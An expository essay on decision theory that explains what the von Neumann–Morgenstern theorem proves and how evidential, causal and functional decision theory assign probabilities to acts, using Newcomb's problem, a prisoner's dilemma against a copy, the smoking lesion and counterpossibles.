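# Why the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not say which probabilities an agent's acts receive

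## What does the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem prove?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices ought to fit with what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, in most examples a person. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated the theorem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944 and published the proof in the second edition in 1947. The theorem concerns an agent who ranks gambles from worse to better. If the ranking obeys a short list of conditions, called axioms, then each possible outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

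The theorem concerns gambles whose probabilities are already given. People deciding what to do rarely face such gambles. Someone deciding whether to press a button has to work out the possible outcomes of pressing it, and their probabilities, before the theorem applies.

### Acts, outcomes and lotteries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces acts, states and outcomes with the example of someone going for a long walk when it might rain. The acts are taking an umbrella and leaving it at home. The states are rain and no rain, which are features of the world that affect how things turn out but are outside the walker's control. An outcome describes how things turn out in every respect the agent cares about. The example has three outcomes: wet, dry but carrying an umbrella, and dry with both hands free. If the walker also minded looking foolish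 with an umbrella in sunshine, then carrying it in sunshine and carrying it in rain would be different outcomes, and there would be four.

Most writers in this field use "probability" to mean degree of belief. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 is confident of rain to degree 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern meant objective chances, such as those of dice and roulette wheels. The mathematics works on either reading, and the two normally coincide when an agent knows the chances, since someone who knows that a coin is fair should believe to degree 0.5 that it will land heads.

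A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, adding up to 1. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery that gives that outcome a probability of 1. The prize in a lottery can be another lottery, in which case the agent considers only the final probabilities. For example, the agent treats a coin toss between a holiday and a ticket with a half chance of the same holiday as a 0.75 chance of the holiday.

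Utility is harder, because it is not obvious what the numbers measure. Decision theorists today mostly treat them as a record of preference, so that an outcome has more utility for an agent just when the agent prefers it. But the order of preference alone is not enough to justify averaging the numbers, as the umbrella example shows. Suppose the walker puts the probability of rain at 0.6, and we score the outcomes in two ways.

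| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella, scale 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella, scale 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Take umbrella, scale 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave umbrella, scale 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

Both scales put the outcomes in the same order, with dry and free at the top and wet at the bottom. But on scale 1 the walker should take the umbrella, and on scale 2 the walker should leave it. If preferences only ranked outcomes, the choice between the scales would be arbitrary, and so would the advice. Early twentieth-century economists, including Vilfredo Pareto, held that preferences do only rank outcomes, and that economists should abandon numerical utility. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann, showed how to measure the distances between outcomes as well, using the choices an agent would make between lotteries.

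### The four axioms

The method works only for an agent whose preferences are coherent. The conditions below restate in words what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives in symbols. A, B and C stand for any lotteries, and a mixture of A with C is a lottery that gives A with some probability and C otherwise.

- Completeness: the agent prefers A to B, or prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
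- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then there is some mixture of A with C that it likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence: the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a mixture of A with C to the same mixture of B with C, provided the mixture leaves A and B some chance.

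Some authors add a fifth condition, that an agent is indifferent between two lotteries with the same final probabilities, however many stages they have. Others build this into the definition of a lottery, as above.

The word "exactly" makes Independence a two-way condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states only one direction, with "at least as good as" in place of strict preference, which is slightly too weak. An agent could prefer the best outcome for certain to every other lottery and be indifferent among all the others, so that a 0.99 chance of the best outcome is worth no more to it than a 0.01 chance. This agent satisfies the one-way version but not the two-way version, and no utilities could describe its preferences.

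Philosophers have disputed all four axioms. Completeness rules out treating two very different things as incomparable, and many doubt that rationality demands so much. The usual defence of Transitivity is that a trader could lead an agent with circular preferences through a series of swaps that leaves it where it began, but with less money. Continuity implies that a person would accept some small enough risk of death for ten dollars. Most people say they would never take such a gamble, though they would cross a street, at a small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

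The most famous objection is to the independence axiom. The French economist Maurice Allais published it in 1953, and one version uses a draw from 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because they see no point in risking a sure $2,400. Many of them also prefer L3 to L4, because they will probably win nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. But L1 and L2 pay the same as each other on tickets 35–100, and so do L3 and L4. On the remaining tickets, L1 pays the same as L3, and L2 pays the same as L4, so Independence requires the same preference in both choices. No utility function u gives both L2 and L3 the higher expected utility in their pairs, because preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34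 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and preferring L3 to L4 requires it to be smaller.

One reply is that the table leaves out regret. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 brings a regret that getting nothing in the other pair does not, so perhaps these are different outcomes and there is no violation. People dispute whether this reply saves the axiom or leaves it without content. In a challenge to the axioms like this one, everyone accepts the probabilities, which anyone can read off the tickets, but people still rank the lotteries in a way that no utilities fit.

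### How the utilities come out

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there are utilities for the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery L that gives outcomes O₁, O₂, …, Oₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + … + pₙ × u(Oₙ).

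The proof builds the utilities from the agent's own preferences. For example, suppose an agent has three possible outcomes, a best, a middling and a worst, and the best has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The agent chooses between the middling outcome for certain and a lottery with some chance of the best and otherwise the worst. It takes the lottery if that chance is 1 and refuses if it is 0. By Continuity, the agent is indifferent at some chance in between. If that chance is 0.7, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7, which means only that the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the best.

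Independence is the main reason that numbers drawn from a few simple choices predict how the agent ranks every other lottery. Its first consequence is that, between two lotteries over only the best and worst outcomes, the agent prefers the one with the higher chance of the best. Suppose one lottery gives a 0.8 chance of the best outcome and the other gives a 0.6 chance, and picture each as 100 tickets. Both pay the best outcome on tickets 1–60 and the worst on tickets 81–100. On tickets 61–80, the first lottery pays the best outcome and the second pays the worst. Independence allows the agent to ignore the tickets on which the lotteries agree, so it prefers the first lottery because it prefers the best outcome to the worst.

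Independence also allows substitution. Suppose a lottery gives a 0.2 chance of the best outcome, a 0.5 chance of the middling one and a 0.3 chance of the worst. The agent is indifferent between the middling outcome and a 0.7 chance of the best, so swapping one for the other inside the lottery makes it neither better nor worse. After the swap only the best and the worst remain, and the chance of the best is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. This is also the lottery's expected utility, so the agent prefers the middling outcome, at 0.7, to the lottery. The same substitution works on any lottery, so every comparison between lotteries reduces to a comparison between two chances of the best outcome, and those chances are the expected utilities.

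Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the construction uses the principle of expected utility to infer utilities from choices, much as a physicist infers an unobservable quantity from its effects. This can seem to define utility as whatever the agent maximises, but the textbook points out that the procedure can fail, because an agent whose preferences break one of the axioms has no utilities to find. So the claim that a rational agent should rank lotteries by expected utility reduces to the claim that its preferences should satisfy the axioms, which they can do even if the agent calculates nothing and has never heard of utility.

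The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends of the scale was arbitrary. With 1 for the worst outcome and 5 for the best, the middling outcome would have a utility of 3.8, which is still seven tenths of the way up. Any set of utilities for an agent can be converted into any other set for the same agent by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are related in the same way. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, but the ratio of one temperature difference to another is the same on both scales.

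In the umbrella example, being dry with an umbrella lies halfway between the worst outcome and the best on scale 1, and a third of the way up on scale 2. The walker can find out which scale is right by asking what chance of staying dry without the umbrella, with a soaking as the alternative, would be as good as carrying it for certain. Leaving the umbrella at home offers a chance of 0.4, so it is a bad bet if the answer is a half and a good one if the answer is a third.

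The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so the theorem does not give absolute amounts of utility or a way to compare one person's utilities with another's. Two people can both place the middling outcome at 0.7 even if one person's outcomes range from torment to a dream come true and the other's range only from bad to slightly less bad. Below, saying that two agents "share" utilities means only that they are indifferent at the same points.

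### Where the button comes in

Suppose Ada and Ben share the utilities above: 1 for the best outcome, 0.7 for the middling one and 0 for the worst. Each already has the middling outcome and can press a button to exchange it for either the best or the worst. Ada thinks pressing would give her the best outcome with probability 0.6. The expected utility of pressing is then 0.6, less than the 0.7 she has, so she doesn't press. Ben thinks the probability is 0.8, so he presses.

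Neither Ada nor Ben has broken an axiom. Both would trade the middling outcome for a ticket with a stated 0.8 chance of the best outcome, and both would decline the trade if the stated chance were 0.6. They agree about every pair of lotteries, so the theorem applies to the same ranking for both. They still do opposite things because they disagree about which lottery they would get by pressing the button.

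The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about preferences among lotteries. A lottery consists of outcomes and their probabilities, and doesn't include what anyone would have to do to get it. Acts such as pressing a button are therefore not objects in the theorem, though the common habit of calling lotteries "risky acts" hides this. The probabilities in the lotteries are an input, from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utilities with the help of the agent's preferences. The step from an act to its lottery is neither an input nor an output, and an agent could get it badly wrong without affecting either. For example, an agent might match buttons to lotteries by the buttons' colour, and its preferences among the lotteries could still satisfy all four axioms.

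The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy already notes this limit. It calls the theorem a very important result for measuring strength of preference, but says "we do not yet really have a decision theory", because the theorem covers only options that come with a probability distribution over outcomes. Its example is a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit. She may have good weather statistics for the region, but she must still judge whether the people who collected them were careful and whether they apply to the day in question. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* entry said the theorem covered only options with an "objective" probability distribution. The current text drops the adjective, which is reasonable because the proof does not depend on where the probabilities come from. Other theorems derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences, and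 the best known is Leonard Savage's, from 1954.

The mountaineer's difficulty is about evidence, and Ada and Ben may also differ in their evidence, since Ben may have seen the wiring. But even an agent whose beliefs are in order needs a way to get from those beliefs to a lottery for each act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general formula for the expected utility of an act uses the probability of each outcome on the supposition that the agent does the act, and the formula is incomplete without an account of what that probability is. This report calls such an account a supposition rule. It takes an act and the agent's beliefs, and returns the lottery by which the agent should judge the act. The rule is easy to overlook in the umbrella example because carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor is a sign of it, so the walker can suppose either act and keep the probability of rain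 at 0.6. The choice of rule starts to matter when an agent's act is evidence about things the agent cannot affect, and causal, evidential and functional decision theory each supply a different rule. Ada and Ben could then have identical beliefs, including about the wiring, and still arrive at 0.6 and 0.8 because they use different rules.

In a copy problem, other instances of the agent face the same choice, and the agent cannot tell from its evidence which instance it is. On the deflationary view, such problems leave the VNM theorem intact and raise only the question of which supposition rule to use. Any puzzle lies in working out which lottery each option amounts to. Once the agent has done that, it can rank the lotteries by expected utility, as Ada and Ben do. The view would be wrong if having copies gave an agent good reason to rank the lotteries in a way that no assignment of utilities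 fits, as many people do with Allais's tickets.

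## How do rival decision theories assign probabilities to an act's outcomes?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she may as well go out. She overlooks that studying makes her more likely to pass.

The chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* in Schwarz's textbook gives utilities and probabilities for the case. The student gives passing a utility of 1 if she has studied and 5 if she hasn't, and failing a utility of −8 if she has studied and −2 if she hasn't. She expects to pass with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and going out has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. So she should study, even though going out is better whether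 she passes or fails.

This calculation uses a different probability of passing for each act. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the general formula, which in slightly simpler symbols is

EU(a) = P(o₁ if a) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ if a) × U(o₂) + … + P(oₙ if a) × U(oₙ).

Here a is an act, the o's are its possible outcomes, and P(o₁ if a) is the probability of the first outcome on the hypothesis that the agent does a, given what the agent has observed. An act's outcomes and their probabilities should together form a lottery. A supposition rule is an account of what "if" means in this formula. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare three such accounts, including their own. They point to a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that fits all three because it does not specify P(o₁ if a).

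The three accounts agree about the student, since studying is both a cause of passing and evidence of it. They disagree when an act is evidence for something it doesn't cause. Events are often evidence for things they don't cause. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads next time, but the first toss doesn't influence the second.

### Three ways to suppose an act

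Richard Jeffrey gave the classic statement of evidential decision theory (EDT) in 1965. An agent who follows EDT interprets "if" as ordinary conditional probability, so P(o if a) is the probability of o and a together, divided by the probability of a. This is, in effect, how likely she would think o was if she learned that she was going to do a.

Schwarz's chapter calls this indicative supposition and contrasts it with subjunctive supposition. If Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, since we know he never used any. If Germany had succeeded in building them, he would probably have used them. Indicative supposition keeps what we know about the war and revises the explanation, while subjunctive supposition works out what would have happened after the change.

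Conditional probability therefore reflects whatever reasons an agent might have had for acting. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a choice between picking up a $1 bill and picking up a $100 bill. Given that a sensible agent takes the $1, she probably has a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if an agent who took the $100 had taken the $1 instead, she would have been poorer. The ratio that defines conditional probability is also undefined when an act has probability 0, so an agent who is certain that she will take the $1 can't use it to calculate the expected utility of taking the $100.

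Causal decision theory (CDT) uses subjunctive supposition and has several versions. Robert Stalnaker suggested the first in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978. On their version, P(o if a) is the agent's probability for the conditional "if I did a, o would result". Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives a case where this rule can fail. Suppose a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Perhaps there is no fact about how the coin would have landed if you had bet, so "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Each then has a probability of 0, and the bet's expected utility is 0, no worse than keeping your money. The rule has not given the bet a lottery, because the probabilities don't add up to 1.

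Lewis's version, from 1981, avoids this. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what the agent does now. One such hypothesis might include the claim that betting would give you a half chance of winning. The agent works out each act's utility under each hypothesis K and averages the results:

EU(a) = P(K₁) × U(K₁ and a) + P(K₂) × U(K₂ and a) + …

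The weights are the agent's probabilities before supposing any act, so an act can't gain from being evidence for a favourable hypothesis.

Another version uses Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each factor to whatever it directly causes. To evaluate an act, the agent performs an intervention on the graph, which means removing the arrows that lead into the act, setting the act's value, and recalculating the probabilities of only its direct and indirect effects. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, contrasts the probability of an effect given that the act happens, which EDT uses, with its probability given that something makes the act happen.

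Brian Skyrms, Howard Sobel and Joyce each have their own version. Gallow proves that these versions agree under fairly mild assumptions, mainly that it is settled what chance each outcome would have if the agent did each act. They also agree on the cases below. On every version, an agent evaluating an act holds fixed the probability of anything the act wouldn't influence.

Functional decision theory (FDT) differs in treating an agent as choosing the output of her decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this procedure as a mathematical function that takes beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Anything that computes the same function on the same input gets the same answer. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine the sum having a different answer on only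 one of them. An agent who follows FDT supposes that her procedure returns *a*. In the situation she imagines, everything that depends on that output changes accordingly, wherever the procedure runs, and everything else stays fixed. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) describes all instances of the function as varying together in these imagined situations.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It includes ordinary causal dependence, since a scribe who copies down a calculator's answers would have written something different if the calculator had shown a different answer. It excludes coincidences, such as a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both being pink, since the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. Their formal version keeps Pearl's graphs but intervenes on a node that represents the function's output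 instead of on the agent's physical act.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case in which these rules disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box, or both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and left it empty otherwise.

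Yudkowsky and Soares give the problem to three agents, Eve (who follows EDT), Carl (CDT) and Fiona (FDT). Utility equals dollars. Eve conditions on her act. If she takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen it, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. If she takes both, it is full with probability 0.01. Carl reasons that the predictor has already acted, so he uses the same probability q that the box is full for both acts. Fiona supposes first that her decision procedure returns "one box" and then that it returns "two boxes". The predictor used an accurate model of that procedure, so she lets the prediction change with the procedure's output and gets the same probabilities as Eve.

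| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Eve (EDT) and Fiona (FDT) | 0.99: $1,000,000; 0.01: $0 | 0.01: $1,001,000; 0.99: $1,000 |
| Their expected utility | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Carl (CDT) | q: $1,000,000; 1 − q: $0 | q: $1,001,000; 1 − q: $1,000 |
| His expected utility | 1,000,000q | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |

Eve and Fiona take one box. Carl takes both, because that is worth 1,000 more to him whatever q is.

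All three agents can accept that the predictor studied their reasoning, that she is right 99% of the time, and that nothing they do now affects what is in the box. They can even start with the same probabilities for their own choices. If each thinks they are equally likely to take one box or both, the probability that the box is full is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. Carl uses this as his q and compares an expected 500,000 from taking one box with 501,000 from taking both. As he becomes sure that he will take both, q falls to 0.01 and he compares 10,000 with 11,000. His lottery for taking both boxes is then the same as Eve's, and they disagree only about what he would get by taking one.

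The three agents also agree about lotteries. Suppose the four lotteries, with Carl's q at 0.5, are offered to them as printed tickets, with no boxes or predictors involved. All three agents rank the tickets in the same order, with expected values of 990,000, 501,000, 500,000 and 11,000. Carl would swap either of his own lotteries for a ticket with a stated 0.99 chance of a million dollars. He takes both boxes because he doesn't think taking only one would give him that chance.

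Eve, Carl and Fiona all rank the tickets by expected utility, using the same utilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem holds in both directions, so all three satisfy its axioms.

Independence supports taking both boxes only if "the box is full" has the same probability under both acts. Taking both gets $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty, which resembles the ticket-by-ticket comparison of Allais's lotteries. But that comparison works because ticket 1 has the same probability whichever lottery the agent picks. "The box is full" meets this condition only on Carl's way of supposing the acts. For Eve and Fiona, its probability is 0.99 under one act and 0.01 under the other, just as the student's probability of passing the exam was 0.9 under one act and 0.2 under the other. Yudkowsky and Soares make the general point that each way of supposing acts comes with its own notion of one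 act dominating another, so an appeal to dominance already assumes one of the disputed ways of supposing acts.

Carl has an argument for taking both boxes that doesn't start from his own formula. In Schwarz's chapter, a friend has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. She will advise taking both boxes whether it is full or empty, so Carl can follow her advice without hearing it. Eve would pay $100,000 to stop anyone from showing her what is in the box. If she saw it, she would take both boxes whatever was there, and taking both is a sign that it is empty. Her expected payoff is therefore $890,000 if she pays and $11,000 if she looks. This result is awkward for EDT, but its defenders reply that people who take one box end up richer.

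The rules can conflict even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance, since with these prizes Eve takes one box whenever its accuracy is above 0.5005. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes predictors that could be accurate enough with present technology by using statistical patterns in how people choose, and argues that a person facing one of them should take both boxes. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and that on some views of consciousness she then couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. In that case, Neal argues, CDT also favours taking one box, since the choice may be what leads the predictor to fill the box, and Carl would be applying the same rule to different beliefs about what his act could cause.

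FDT also handles the agent's observations unusually. In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it full. Eve and Carl see the million and compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, so they each take both boxes. Fiona sees the same million but considers what would follow from each answer her procedure could return on seeing a full box. If it returned "both", the predictor would almost certainly have left the box empty. Assuming that she would take both on seeing an empty box, taking one is worth 990,010 to her and taking both is worth 11,000, so she leaves the $1,000. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, counts the case against FDT partly because Fiona's lotteries include outcomes that she can see haven't happened. That is not an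 objection to how she ranks lotteries, which still follows expected utility.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who can't communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Here the other player is an exact copy of the agent, in an identical room, and each player cares only about its own payoff. The table gives the agent's utilities.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
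|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | +1 | −1 |
| Agent defects | +2 | 0 |

This is the simplest form of copy problem. Both players run the same reasoning on the same evidence, so they will do the same thing. Lewis pointed out in 1979 that it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction.

Eve is certain of this, so she expects +1 conditional on cooperating and 0 conditional on defecting. Fiona gets the same two figures by supposing in turn that the procedure she shares with her copy returns each answer. Eve and Fiona therefore both cooperate. Carl notes that his choice has no effect on his copy's, and gives the copy some probability c of cooperating. If he cooperates, he expects c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1, and if he defects, he expects c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0 = 2c. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of c, so Carl and his copy both defect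 and each get 0.

For Eve and Fiona, cooperating yields +1 for certain and defecting yields 0 for certain. For Carl, cooperating yields +1 with probability c and −1 otherwise, and defecting yields +2 with probability c and 0 otherwise, where c is the probability he assigns to his copy cooperating. Carl shares their preference for a certain +1 over a certain 0, but he doesn't believe those are the lotteries on offer. When he evaluates his acts, he treats defecting while his copy cooperates as possible, even though he knows it can't happen.

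Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object to CDT on these grounds. Their payoffs are all 1 higher, so their causal agent compares 2p with 2p + 1. This doesn't affect the choice, because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. They say in a footnote that they assume von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences for simplicity, and that the problems of decision theory would arise however one encoded the preferences. This fits the deflationary view well. Soares and Fallenstein think that Carl goes badly wrong against his copy, but they blame how he imagines his alternatives and don't criticize how he ranks lotteries.

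They would also accept Carl's calculation for a programmer who can rewrite one of the two agents after the copying but before either acts. The programmer should make that agent defect, since changing one agent alone leaves the other as it was. Carl and Fiona disagree about whether an agent should evaluate its own choice as though someone were intervening on it from outside. Many decision theorists side with Carl.

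Eve may still cooperate when the match is imperfect. If the other player matches her choice with probability m, she expects m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1 from cooperating and 2 × (1 − m) = 2 − 2m from defecting, so she cooperates when m is above 0.75. At 0.9, which Soares and Fallenstein mention as a case where cooperating still seems prudent, she expects 0.8 from cooperating and 0.2 from defecting. Fiona needs to know why the choices match as well as the value of m.

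### The smoking lesion

So far FDT has agreed with EDT except over the transparent boxes. The smoking lesion is the standard case for distinguishing them. In this imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version in which smoking is a perfect sign of the lesion, so that the figures for Newcomb's problem carry over, with refraining corresponding to taking one box and smoking to taking both.

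Eve therefore expects 990,000 from refraining and 11,000 from smoking, so she refrains. Carl holds the probability of cancer fixed and smokes, for a gain of 1,000. Fiona also smokes. Unlike the predictor, the lesion has no model of her reasoning, so whether cancer develops doesn't depend on what her procedure returns. Most people share the intuition that refraining is pointless here, since it would remove the evidence of the lesion but not the lesion itself.

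Defenders of EDT have a good reply, called the tickle defence. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, then an agent who notices the desire already has the evidence that smoking would give her. In the version above, a strong desire to smoke makes it practically certain that Eve has the lesion. Her probability of cancer is then 0.99 whether she smokes or not, so refraining is worth 10,000 and smoking is worth 11,000, and she smokes. Vassend's causal explanation is that the desire lies on the path from the lesion to smoking, so conditioning on the desire removes the correlation between smoking and cancer, just as conditioning on the lesion would. The defence requires that Eve can detect the desire. Yudkowsky and Soares had to assume that she can't, and that Fiona doesn't know whether she enjoys smoking.

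Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, raises a further difficulty by representing the smoking lesion problem as a system of equations, each of which computes one factor from its causes. For agents who follow EDT or CDT, two variables fully determine the act: the decision theory the agent follows and the agent's beliefs about the population. If the lesion affects neither, it can't affect whether such an agent smokes. In a population made up entirely of such agents, the lesion would have no influence on smoking, so the correlation in the story must come from people who choose in some other way. Sjölander notes that the lesion could influence smoking by altering the agent's theory or beliefs, but that is no longer the usual story about a craving.

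Yudkowsky and Soares concede much the same. If Eve lived among people who reasoned as she does, none of them would smoke, and the statistics that worry her would be false. They conclude that the problem is "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it, though they use it in the same paper as one of the main cases in which FDT does better than EDT.

"Functional Decision Theory" replaces the smoking lesion problem with one in which self-knowledge doesn't help. Eve, who follows evidential decision theory, hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that there are no termites, so she compares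 a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and pays. She would do the same if she knew all her own desires. Carl, who follows causal decision theory, refuses because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, also refuses, because she compares the average losses from a procedure that pays and one that refuses. If t is the probability of termites before any letter, the first loses 1,000,000t + 1,000 × (1 − t) dollars on average, and the second loses 1,000,000t.

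FDT and EDT can also disagree about Newcomb's problem. In Sjölander's diagram for that problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. He says the arrow belongs there if the predictor can measure things that the theory affects, such as eye movements or neural activity, but not if the predictor uses only facts such as age, sex and education. Eve takes one box against either kind of predictor, as long as the correlation is strong enough. For Fiona, a prediction based on age and education is more like the lesion, so she should take both boxes. The philosopher William MacAskill raises this as an objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), where he claims that FDT fails to recommend taking one box in most instances of Newcomb's problem, although doing so was supposed to be among its attractions.

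### Supposing the impossible

FDT has a difficulty that the other two rules don't, because it requires an agent to suppose something mathematically impossible. If Fiona's procedure, given her beliefs about the boxes, returns "one box", that is a mathematical fact, and it could no more have been false than 6288 + 1048 could have been 7335. Yet to evaluate taking both boxes, Fiona has to suppose that the same function returns "two boxes" on the same input. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible.

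In 2018 Schwarz published his critical referee report on the paper under the title *On Functional Decision Theory*. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, he argues that any conclusion follows mathematically from a mathematical falsehood. If supposing a falsehood means following its mathematical consequences, then supposing that Fiona's procedure returns "two boxes" would imply that the opaque box is both empty and full. FDT would then give her no usable probability for either.

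Yudkowsky and Soares reject a natural repair, in which Fiona asks what would happen if she used a different function. The predictor modelled the function she actually uses, so if she imagines using another one, the prediction stays the same. For the prediction to change too, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the new one, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

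They reply that the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People are also fairly good at thinking about how others would have predicted them if they had been going to choose differently. Fiona only needs a theory of impossible suppositions about her own procedure's output. This reply seems right for an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do. It is less convincing for one who has, because the mathematicians' reasoning depends on their not knowing whether the conjecture is true.

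Carl also has to suppose something impossible, because in a deterministic world he can do only one thing, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, and he has to imagine doing another. But what he imagines contradicts physical facts, not arithmetic, and Pearl gives an account of how to learn from observation and experiment which things would change if he acted differently. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no such account for subjunctive dependence. Their formula takes a graph of these dependencies as given, and they say that how to discover the graph is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

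Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks the problem is smaller than both sides suppose. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer to one particular function, or to whichever function the agent happens to use. On the second reading, the agent's decision algorithm could have returned something else, because the agent might have had a different algorithm. Most people don't know what algorithm they use, so the second reading suits them, and Kocurek argues that it still gives FDT's usual answers in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. But an agent that knows exactly which function it runs, and is sure that it would run the same one whatever the output, must still suppose something impossible when it considers a different output. An artificial agent with access to its own source code might be in that position, and Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT partly with such agents in mind.

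It is also unclear whether FDT returns a lottery at all for these agents. If someone supposes that A is both true and false, A and its negation each seem to get a probability of 1, for a total of 2. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't apply to an option with such probabilities, just as it didn't apply to the coin bet whose probabilities added up to 0. Kocurek solves this by distinguishing the agent's word "not", which may behave strangely under an impossible supposition, from the theorist's, which doesn't. The probabilities then add up to 1 in the theorist's language. Several worked-out theories of counterpossibles could fill in the rest, and Kocurek leaves open which is best.

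FDT also needs a way to determine which physical processes run the same function as the agent. MacAskill argues that there is no fact of the matter. A later blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, discusses two calculators that are alike except that the second, from a foreign country, puts a minus sign in front of the numbers it displays. The second may be computing the negative of each answer, or it may be computing the same answers as the first, in a country where people write positive numbers with a minus sign. The calculator's internal workings do not determine which description is correct. The same problem arises when a predictor makes notes about Fiona on paper, since someone has to say what the notes stand for.

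Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what functions and computations are. They require that Fiona's suppositions change all and only the things that depend on her procedure's output, and leave aside for now how she finds out which things those are. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares says that a predictor only needs to contain the algorithm a person applies to the problem in front of her, not the whole person with all her memories and sensations. This makes it easier for a predictor to count as depending on her procedure's output, but it doesn't provide a test for whether a given predictor does.

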